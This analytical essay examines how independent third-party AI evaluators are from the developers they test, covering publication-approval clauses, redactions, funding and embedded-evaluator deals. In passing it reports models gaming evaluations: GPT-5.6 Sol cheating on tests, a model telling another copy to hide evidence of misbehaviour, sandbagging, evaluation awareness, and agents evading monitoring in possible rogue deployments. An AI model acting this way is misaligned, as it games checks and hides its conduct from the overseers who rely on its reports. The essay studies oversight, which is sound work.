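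The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so if OpenAI refused approval, the evaluator could not publish the finding or quote the clause that prevented it. Readers can see redactions in a published report, but they might never learn that a report was blocked. In practice OpenAI has been more open, publishing the excerpts and letting METR disclose that its reports needed approval.

These clauses require approval for all results, and none mentions unfavourable ones. But a developer has little reason to block a good result, so the published results could still look better than the full set.

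### When an evaluator can publish anyway

The contracts contain several exceptions. The evaluator may repeat anything already public, so if OpenAI reported the 5% figure in its system card, the evaluator could discuss it. It may use information it already had or properly received from somebody else. It may also disclose what a law or court order requires, but under the researcher agreement it must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

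The excerpts have no exception for a voluntary warning to a regulator. OpenAI's whistleblowing policy may help. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that regularly grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), that the policy protects suppliers and research collaborators from retaliation and also protects disclosures to agencies that enforce the law. It is unclear how much this would help an evaluator who warned of a danger that broke no law.

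The researcher agreement also lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model is likely to be obsolete. For most purposes, the exception for results from a publicly available version is the useful one. The table shows how the rules would apply to the example.

| What the evaluator wants to publish | Does it need OpenAI's approval? |
|---|---|
| Results from the snapshot, before release | Yes |
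| Results from the snapshot, after OpenAI releases a later version | Yes, because the snapshot itself is still unreleased |
| The same test, run separately on the public model | No |
| Evidence from raw reasoning traces that the public cannot see | Probably |
| A finding that OpenAI has already published | No |
| Results from a model that OpenAI uses only internally | Yes, though the researcher agreement has the two-year limit |

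If the released model still switches off its monitoring, the evaluator can therefore show this without OpenAI's help, but only after people have started using the model. If OpenAI fixed the fault before release, the evaluator would need approval to reveal that it had existed. Under this rule, Apollo's findings on the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 would have stayed confidential even after Anthropic released the model, unless Anthropic published them, as it did.

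The rule can also mean that a result is published without the evidence needed to interpret it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its deployment or cause OpenAI to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, which suggests that it was not sandbagging. But in 52% of these runs, its reasoning traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% of the comparison runs.

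An evaluator could rerun the tests on the public model and publish the scores freely. It would probably need approval to publish the evidence of awareness, because that came from traces the public cannot see. OpenAI publicised both results in this case. Still, evaluators with deeper access get better evidence and have less freedom to publish it than those who test only the public product.

Some testers get early access on less restrictive terms. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), for safety researchers who wanted to try models such as o3-mini before release, contain no clause about publication, though OpenAI's general business terms also apply. The early access terms allow OpenAI to review the researchers' prompts and to end access without notice.

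### Who has the final say over system cards

Many readers learn about outside evaluators' findings only from the system card. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, OpenAI said that the card contains excerpts from the evaluator's report that both sides have agreed on or written, and that OpenAI has "the final say" over the content. Sometimes OpenAI writes its own summary and shows it to the evaluator before release.

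OpenAI can stop an evaluator from publishing a report that OpenAI considers inaccurate. An evaluator that considers OpenAI's summary inaccurate can object, but OpenAI decides whether to change it. The evaluator may also be unable to publish a correction that relies on confidential results.

The survey also asked which publishing arrangements applied to outside findings. In 2026 OpenAI selected all but one of the six arrangements listed, omitting only a commitment to reproduce an evaluator's report in the system card without redactions. It selected "Findings remain internal", which it had not done in 2025. At least some outside findings were therefore never published. OpenAI did not necessarily suppress them, since some may have been minor or dangerous to publish.

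In its 2026 answers, OpenAI also listed US CAISI, UK AISI and METR as having no financial ties to the company, but listed Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular, a security firm, only as having no governance ties. This suggests that the last three had some financial relationship with OpenAI beyond the free model use it offers every assessor, but OpenAI did not describe one.

### METR's notes on independence

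METR discloses in a "note on independence" at the top of each of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol reports that OpenAI approved the report. A long footnote explains what the approval meant in practice.

According to METR, it had an "informal understanding" with OpenAI that OpenAI would check for confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions or tone in response to the review. It could publish anything that depended only on public access. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

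The footnote is reassuring about these two reports, and METR's candour about the legal position makes it easier to believe. But the informal understanding isn't binding, so it could fail for a future report when it matters most, such as when a finding is serious enough to delay a launch.

METR also supports developers' right to review such reports. It values developers sharing technical details in confidence, and prefers to try new kinds of evaluation before adding the friction of formal oversight.

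OpenAI approved the GPT-5.6 Sol report, in which METR found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. For its evaluation, METR had the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a risk questionnaire.

In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a secret set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it treated such runs. Discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR published all three figures but endorsed none of them.

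METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It also reported incidents inside OpenAI, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

When METR published its evaluation of Sol in June 2026, only a small group of OpenAI's partners could use the model. If METR's contract defined confidential information the same way as the published excerpts, the whole evaluation was confidential and OpenAI could have blocked its publication. OpenAI's approval of the cheating results is only modest evidence of its openness, because METR could have repeated those tests after general release. Its decision to let METR publish the internal incidents is stronger evidence, because METR could have learned about them only from OpenAI. But METR presented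 those incidents as a sign that OpenAI's monitoring worked, which made them easier to approve.

Confidentiality can keep readers from checking an evaluator's evidence even when nobody is trying to hide a bad result. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR projected that OpenAI's models might, at worst, reach a time horizon of about 13 hours by April 2026, and it adopted 20 hours as a cautious upper limit. Confidential information from OpenAI made METR more confident in this limit. The report identifies which assumption the information supports but does not disclose the information, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of it.

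### How the developers' terms compare

The table covers terms that were public by the summer of 2026. Most of the entries for Anthropic and Google come from a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which found nothing about Meta's outside testing. "Not public" marks terms that appear in neither the institute's surveys nor the documents discussed here. The last row covers METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from models that the four companies used internally.

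| Developer | Approval before publication | Redaction | Disclosure of redactions | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Required for findings on unreleased models | Yes, as part of its review | No published duty; METR has disclosed the review | Offered to all assessors, whatever they find; some decline |
| Anthropic | Evaluators may publish after review; any right to refuse is not public | Yes | Not public for evaluators' reports; Anthropic marks redactions in its own sabotage reports | Not public; METR gets free access |
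| Google | Not public; Google staff wrote the reports on outside tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not public | Not public | Paid, whatever the evaluators conclude |
| Meta | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public; METR gets free access |
| All four, in METR's pilot | Not required for the public report | Yes | Only if METR thought them highly relevant to its conclusions | METR took no payment |

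Google did not name its outside testers in 2025. In the 2026 survey it named Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Apollo's own list of system-card work has no entry for a Google model, so someone who relied on that list would not know that the evaluation had taken place. This does not show that Google blocked a report, since Apollo may not have planned one.

Anthropic has been the most open about redactions, at least in its own reports. In October 2025 it gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage its work, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes. It also shared an unredacted report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR could then compare the redacted and unredacted versions and publish its opinion of what Anthropic had left out.

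METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed the redactions in the Opus 4.6 report by four criteria: their scope, Anthropic's reasons for them, the balance between its interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. Anthropic had made five redactions, each marked with a footnote, and attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and thought Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little harm to its interests. Overall, METR agreed that publishing the five passages would have harmed Anthropic more than it would have helped readers.

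METR did not apply the same test to Anthropic's private answers to more than two dozen questions, and some of those answers changed the review. For example, METR had wanted more analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused AI safety research less often than earlier models did. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained the cause privately, so readers do not know what the explanation was. METR also learned from the private answers that Anthropic's experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems, and it published this.

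OpenAI's playbook recommends that evaluators disclose what they tested, how much computing power they used and how they checked for problems such as cheating, all "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". Its list does not include whether the developer approved or redacted the report, which readers need to know to tell whether an omission was the evaluator's choice.

### Which reasons justify which kind of control

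Developers' strongest reason for controlling publication is to protect trade secrets. An evaluator may not realise that a detail in a reasoning trace reveals how the company trained the model, so it makes sense for the developer to read a draft. The right to redact is enough for this, because the developer can remove the detail and leave the finding.

The hard cases are those in which the information a developer wants to keep secret is also evidence for the evaluator's conclusion. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, which reported on negotiations over new contracts in October 2026, quotes a person familiar with earlier dealings who described arguments over this overlap. The overlap can be large. METR (2026) puts internal incidents in its most sensitive category of data, alongside model architecture and release dates, but an incident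 in which a model evaded its monitoring is also what a reader most needs to know about. Marking a redaction and explaining its effect on the conclusion would not resolve such a dispute, but would let outsiders know that it existed.

Security is a good reason to limit what evaluators hold. In March 2026 thieves stole a METR credential for public models and used it for three weeks, spending credits worth about $600,000. In May attackers searched METR's systems for weaknesses, possibly seeking access to unreleased models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database containing some sensitive model data. METR believes nobody took any of it, but it called both incidents near-misses and hired a head of security.

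However, no review of METR's publications would have prevented either incident. The incidents are a reason to have rules about storage, passwords and who can see what, many of which METR already had. For instance, METR discusses unreleased models under codenames and hides their outputs from staff not working on them. Its confidentiality policy also bars staff from commenting on a developer using non-public information. This protects secrets but also prevents a worried employee from hinting in conversation at what an official report leaves out.

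Letting the developer see a draft and reply to it can make the report more accurate, because evaluators make mistakes and the developer may be the only one who knows that a bug affected the version they tested. But the developer has an interest in the outcome, so it should not decide which disputed claims are true. It could publish its objections alongside the report, much as Anthropic did when it disputed Apollo's methods in the Opus 4 system card.

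Dangerous details, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards, justify redaction or delay. OpenAI's playbook reports that UK AISI found a way to make GPT-5.5 answer every malicious hacking request in a test set, but does not print the method. Similarly, an outside researcher found the flaw that exposed METR's database and reported it privately. METR took the service offline and paid a reward, and the public heard about it later. The delay protected the data, and METR did not need the power to keep the flaw secret permanently.

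An approval right does more than these measures only when the developer wants to stop a whole report. The best argument for it applies to secret models, since even a heavily redacted report would reveal that the model exists. But delaying publication until release would solve this for most models. For those that stay inside the company, an evaluator could publish combined findings from several developers without naming the model.

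Developers could also argue that they would share less without the right to approve what evaluators publish. That argument was more persuasive when outside evaluation was new. By May 2026, though, OpenAI had shared raw reasoning traces and internal information for METR's pilot without a right to approve the public report. A month later, METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol still needed OpenAI's approval.

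## Do evaluators hold back to keep their access?

None of the four companies covered by METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) had the right to block its publication. But an evaluator that wants to work with a company again may censor itself. The most direct evidence available on this question is a footnote to the report's summary, in which METR discusses this pressure.

For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning traces. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside the companies in February and March could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within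 months.

### What METR left out

Each company could withdraw from the exercise without public mention until it approved the release of its non-public information. METR wrote each company a private report before that approval, so a company could apparently read the findings about itself and then leave. There is no sign that any company did, but under these terms the public probably wouldn't hear about it.

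Companies could also redact or anonymise their own non-public information, and METR said it decided subjectively which redactions to mention. It acknowledged that companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that the report did not mark these removals. The published claims may therefore look less well supported than they were.

METR says its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. For example, it offered the silent exit, objected to redactions only when they were fairly serious, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

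METR stands by its conclusions. It says it left out unflattering claims when they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and then made only minor edits. It also says it had more editorial independence than in earlier work with developers. All this is plausible, and an evaluator with something to hide would be unlikely to have written the footnote.

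Cutting a claim that is both weak and irrelevant is careful editing, provided METR would also have cut a flattering claim with the same weaknesses. If it set a higher bar for unflattering claims, the report would favour the companies even though METR could defend each omission. METR does not address whether it applied the same standard to both. A reader's comment on the summary states that METR left the claims out to preserve its relationships, but METR says it did so because they were weak.

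Readers may lose more from the decision to avoid comparisons than from the missing claims. METR had seen the internal models and monitoring of four competitors, which almost nobody else has. A regulator would want to know which company's monitoring was weakest. Perhaps some companies would have refused to take part if METR had planned to rank them. In that case, METR had to choose between a report without comparisons and a report on fewer companies.

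### Unfavourable findings that did appear

Evaluators have published much that developers would not have chosen to publicize. Apollo Research advised against deploying an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, reported sandbagging in Claude Sonnet 4.5, found record evaluation awareness in Muse Spark and declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model it had tested. It also found new vulnerabilities in the internal monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NPR, SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI gave it four business days with GPT-6 Astra after agreeing to five.

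The evaluators did not obviously lose access after publishing such findings. Anthropic brought Apollo back for Sonnet 4.5 four months after the Opus 4 report. After METR described the limits of its May report, it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It also published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report in the autumn.

The record is less clear for Apollo after February 2026, when it declined to assess Opus 4.6. Apollo's list of system-card work, which runs to July, has no later Anthropic entry. Anthropic may have stopped asking, Apollo may have refused another short testing window, or either may have been too busy. It would be wrong to infer from this gap that Anthropic penalised Apollo, particularly since Anthropic had said it remained interested in working with Apollo.

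Most of these findings were also about a model, or a system the developer could repair. Developers can accept such findings more easily than a finding that their managers ignored a warning or misled the public. So an evaluator could be frank about models and still be cautious about criticising the people who build them.

### How softened reports would affect a reader

Suppose an evaluator tests 100 models, of which 20 have a serious fault. It catches 12 of the 20 and never raises a false alarm. It reports "no concern" for the 80 sound models and the 8 faulty ones it missed. A reader who trusts a "no concern" report will be wrong in 8 of 88 cases, or about 9%.

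Now suppose the evaluator reports half of its 12 bad findings as "no concern". There are then 94 such reports, and 14 of them cover models with a serious fault, so a reader who trusts a "no concern" report will be wrong 15% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for better tests.

| Faulty models caught | "No concern" is wrong if the evaluator reports every bad finding | "No concern" is wrong if it softens half |
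|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 8 of 88 (9%) | 14 of 94 (15%) |
| 16 of 20 | 4 of 84 (5%) | 12 of 92 (13%) |
| 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 (0%) | 10 of 90 (11%) |

Softening reports cancels most of the benefit of better tests. Catching 16 faults instead of 12 cuts the error from 9% to 5% if the evaluator doesn't soften its report, but only from 15% to 13% if it does. Even a perfect test leaves the error at 11% when the report is softened. An evaluator that writes gentler reports in return for longer testing windows and deeper access could easily leave its readers worse off.

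Let f be the share of models with a serious fault, d the share of those faults that the evaluator detects, and s the share of its bad findings that it softens. The evaluator then detects and reports a share q = d(1 − s) of the faults, and the chance that a "no concern" report is wrong is f(1 − q) / (1 − fq). Detection and softening affect this chance only through q, so readers cannot tell from the reports whether the tests were weak or the evaluator softened its findings. For example, an evaluator that catches 12 faults and softens 6 publishes the same reports as one that catches 6 and softens none.

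The unfavourable findings above are therefore only limited evidence of independence. They show that evaluators don't soften everything, so s is less than 1. But an evaluator that published six warnings could have found six faults and reported them all, or found twelve and held back on half of them.

An evaluator might also withhold a bad finding, as the silent exit in METR's exercise allowed. If it withheld 6 of its 12 bad findings, 8 of its 88 "no concern" reports would still be wrong. But a reader who took the missing reports as good news would trust 94 models, 14 of which would have a serious fault.

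The 50% figure is only an illustration, and nothing suggests it is close to the real rate. METR admits leaving out some claims it considered weak, but that is very different from finding a serious problem and reporting none.

### Who pays the evaluators

A developer could not easily cut off METR's funding. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it says it also refuses donations made by employees of the leading developers or at their direction. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a small amount from advising the EU's AI Office.

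In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC (2026) compares this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Donors may pay commitments over several years, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but METR clearly has much more money than it did. It had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026.

METR benefits from developers' free tokens, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. According to NPR, METR disclosed in one of its reports that the free tokens and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to keep relations with developers "cordial". Donors may also be more willing to fund an evaluator that has access to unreleased models. If so, METR's income depends indirectly on developers even though they don't pay it.

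Outsiders can only partly check whether evaluators hold back to keep their access. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding, relationships with developers and access to unreleased models among the subjects its confidentiality policy covers. METR publishes a list of donors, but it could keep the details of a particular relationship secret.

Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, arguing that evaluators should be paid as they are in larger, established industries (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). It does not accept work if the fee depends on the result, and it takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also bars staff from evaluating developers in which they have a financial interest.

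These rules address the crudest conflict of interest, a developer paying more for a good report, but they cannot remove an evaluator's incentive to win the next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in comments to CNBC whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report. The risk is larger for Apollo than for METR, because Apollo would lose fees as well as access if it broke with OpenAI.

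Apollo Research has other sources of money. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, helped start it with a grant (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). In January 2026 Apollo cited growing market demand for its research and evaluations, and set up a separate product team. Its monitoring software, Watcher, is designed for security teams and engineers, according to Apollo's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026).

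Income from Watcher could make Apollo less dependent on developers' fees. It also gives Apollo a commercial reason to find that agents misbehave, because alarming results help to sell monitoring. This incentive could make Apollo's findings harsher, whereas most discussion of conflicts of interest assumes that money makes evaluators more lenient.

Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in with METR, depends on philanthropy. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, awarded Redwood about $36.6 million in November 2025. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. TNW argues that the next wave of donations will come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, so the budget for scrutinising these companies would shrink if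 their value fell.

TNW's argument concerns how much scrutiny there will be and has little bearing on whether a donor would soften a report. A foundation that holds no shares in a developer has no obvious reason to want a lenient report. The worry would be stronger if employees with large shareholdings became major donors to the groups that test their employer. METR's ban on such donations guards against this, though it leaves METR with fewer potential donors.

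Consultancies have a different conflict. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to companies. An unfavourable report could therefore put that business at risk as well as the evaluation fee. Anthropic has said publicly that there is no settled system for funding evaluators, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

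### Careers and friendships

Many evaluators have worked for the companies they now assess. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 after three years there and founded what became METR. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that she wanted a neutral outside organisation to develop evaluations, and that she considered herself one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025 amid accusations that the company was censoring unfavourable research about AI's economic effects. METR's staff list now includes a Tom Cunningham, apparently the same person.

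These moves are not evidence that former employees go easy on their old employer. Those who left in frustration might judge it too harshly. Former employees also know how such a company works, which helps them ask better questions.

Staff moving from evaluators to developers could be more of a problem, because someone who hopes to work for OpenAI has a reason not to antagonise it. Nobody appears to publish figures on how often staff make this move. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", which should reduce the temptation to leave for a developer.

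Friendships between evaluators and developers' staff are hard to regulate. METR has disclosed that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI developers, and that some people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with developers' staff. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, which is meant to balance the risk of bias against the skills that an evaluation needs.

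Completely separating evaluators from developers would be difficult in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear power and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Strict rules might leave evaluations to people who understand the models poorly and are easier for developers to mislead.

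The evaluators are also connected to each other. Ryan Greenblatt was Redwood's chief scientist when he and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face break-in. METR now lists him among its technical staff. Two groups that share people and donors may miss the same things, so their agreement should count for somewhat less than that of unconnected groups.

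### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on the developer's employees, who answer their questions and know which documents exist. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak said OpenAI told him in person that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

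Balesni similarly said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he called the dismissals "pretextual" and invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns. Wang said the dismissals signalled to other employees that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

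OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said its investigation confirmed that the three researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, which it called a significant breach of trust. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, but it has not published the details. The company said it agreed with the recommendations in the former employees' open letter, which asked it to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models.

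The two accounts may be partly compatible. Korbak's job required him to share non-public information with METR, but OpenAI could still believe he shared more than its procedures allowed. Whether the dismissals were fair then depends on three things that are not public: what he was authorised to share, what he did share, and whether OpenAI enforced its rules equally against people who had not criticised it.

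The effect on other employees depends only partly on who is right. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If that fear is common, employees will volunteer less information, and evaluators will miss faults even if they don't soften their findings. In the example above, d would fall while s stayed the same. But this account comes from someone in a dispute with the company, and OpenAI's remaining employees had mostly not commented.

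The former employees also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but this had not happened by November. On 22 October METR published the results of three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's internal monitoring, and in November OpenAI signed its embedded-evaluator agreement with METR. The agreement does not show whether employees speak as freely to METR as they did before.

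### What evidence would settle the question

METR's own account shows that the wish to preserve relationships has affected what an evaluator publishes, but not that it has changed a conclusion about risk. Money, friendships and the hope of future contracts make such a change plausible, and the OpenAI dismissals could make evaluators' sources more cautious, but none of this shows that an evaluator has softened a serious finding.

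Some of the evidence that could settle this question already exists. METR wrote private reports for the four companies in its pilot before it wrote the public one. Someone with access to all five reports and no stake in the outcome could count how many of the favourable and unfavourable statements in the private reports METR left out of the public one. If METR left out a quarter of each, its defence that it chose statements for relevance would look strong. If it left out a tenth of the favourable statements and half of the unfavourable ones, it would be hard to believe that relevance alone explained the choice.

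Retesting models after release would show how often a verdict of "no concern" was wrong. It would measure q, the share of serious faults that evaluators both detect and report. To distinguish faults that evaluators missed from ones they found but played down, a reviewer would also need the evaluator's original notes or private report.

It would be easier to compare METR's reports on partner companies with its reports on DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR's *Featured Research* marks "no company involvement", because both sets are public. But the comparison would be less informative. The models differ, and METR learned much more about its partners' models, so a difference in tone might reflect a difference in knowledge.

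A full list of engagements, including those that companies ended early and those that evaluators declined, would show whether developers stop inviting evaluators who criticise them. It would need to include the reason each engagement ended, or cases such as Apollo's absence from Anthropic's recent system cards would remain ambiguous. To assess the dismissals, an independent reviewer would need to see the messages OpenAI objected to and the rules it says the three employees broke.

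## Do the embedded-evaluator agreements of autumn 2026 loosen the dependence?

For the Hugging Face investigation in August, three outside researchers worked in OpenAI's offices. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to admit outsiders for longer. The terms of that investigation are a useful baseline for judging whether the new agreements make evaluators any less dependent on developers.

### Six days at OpenAI

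Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first, which lasted two days from the evening of 29 July. It invited the researchers back on 5 August, after they had questioned how it had put together the data, and again on 15 August, after they had noted in a second report that the data was incomplete. They got a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, when they also learned that a word they had taken for a project stage was the name of one of the agents.

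OpenAI chose the dates the researchers could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The investigation covered seven agreed questions. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day. Fortune (2026) describes that report as the full account of events before and after the attack. The outside researchers had not seen it in advance and did not check its claims.

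METR took no payment but accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models, and estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 worth. Much of that went on AI agents that read the transcripts, because there were over a thousand, each extremely long. The researchers could not run the main model involved in the incident because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

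OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report. The researchers' private report contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. The researchers paraphrased others in curly brackets. For each redaction, the two sides tried to agree on wording that would show readers something was missing. If they could not, a statement at the top of the report would disclose that OpenAI had removed something important. These terms were better than those for METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had to approve that report as a whole.

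The researchers called their investigation independent, praised OpenAI's openness and thought the work set an excellent precedent. Some readers replied that no other industry would use that word when the company being investigated sets the scope, edits the text and decides whether to invite anyone next time. The magazine Mother Jones called the study incomplete, partly because the researchers admitted that the AI agents they relied on had much worse judgement than people.

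The researchers controlled their methods, and when they complained about missing data, OpenAI supplied more. It probably helped that they could have disclosed the gaps if OpenAI had refused. But they also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say they knew a report like theirs might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting it, but they stand by their conclusions.

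In May, METR said it wanted to protect its own relationships with companies. The concern in August was wider, because even an evaluator that never expected to work with OpenAI again might worry about putting off other developers, and refusing payment does not remove that worry.

### What METR asked for

On 28 July, the day before the first visit, METR published a proposal for investigating incidents of this kind. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They would also look for the root cause, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether it had emerged suddenly, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

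METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The August investigation was the narrower kind. OpenAI's staff answered questions and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts, but the researchers could neither run the main model nor assess the planned fixes. Their report therefore contains far more about what the agents did than about how training had led them to do it.

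In October, METR made proposals for embedded work in general, which Reuters summarises as private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, METR thought evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. This is a sensible standard because the access varies with the question. Someone studying sabotage has little use for customer records but may well need the training code.

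### Pledges and bargaining

By then the companies had made large promises. In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators and promised them "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

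Later that month, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that listed independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. The signatories did not settle how the evaluation should work. Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter, which more than 200 researchers signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation.

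Anthropic and OpenAI privately sought more control than their public statements suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic had apparently softened its position by 8 October.

The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch embedded teams, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR has since reached agreements with both companies, so any such ban evidently does not cover whole organisations, though it could still cover individual staff. OpenAI's published protocols include a section on "cool off periods".

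Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators already known to it controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it was only redacting confidential information, not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. These replies do not contradict the sources' account of early October, because the companies were describing their position after a week of fast-moving talks.

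### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. It is developing three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, and they can challenge the redactions in public.
3. Those in the third have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to the second.

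METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted content.

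The right to question redactions gives METR some bargaining power that it lacked at OpenAI in June. Readers would still not know what Anthropic had removed, but Anthropic would have to consider how it would look if METR publicly called a redaction unjustified. The ban on information about architecture seems a reasonable way to protect a trade secret, though it could make one safety question harder to answer. Experts worry that some new designs could make models' reasoning unreadable, and METR would have to judge from the outputs whether that had happened.

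The tiers also give newcomers an incentive to be agreeable. SecureBio, a biosecurity group in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. This may not change what SecureBio writes, and its record of disclosing OpenAI's short testing windows suggests that it isn't timid. But Anthropic will make that decision after reading the review, and must approve the review before anyone else can read it. Anthropic could remove the incentive by promising wider rights on a fixed date, whatever the review concludes.

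In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The plans covered adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. In October the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Anthropic described its partnerships other than the one with METR as early, with more limited access and publication rights.

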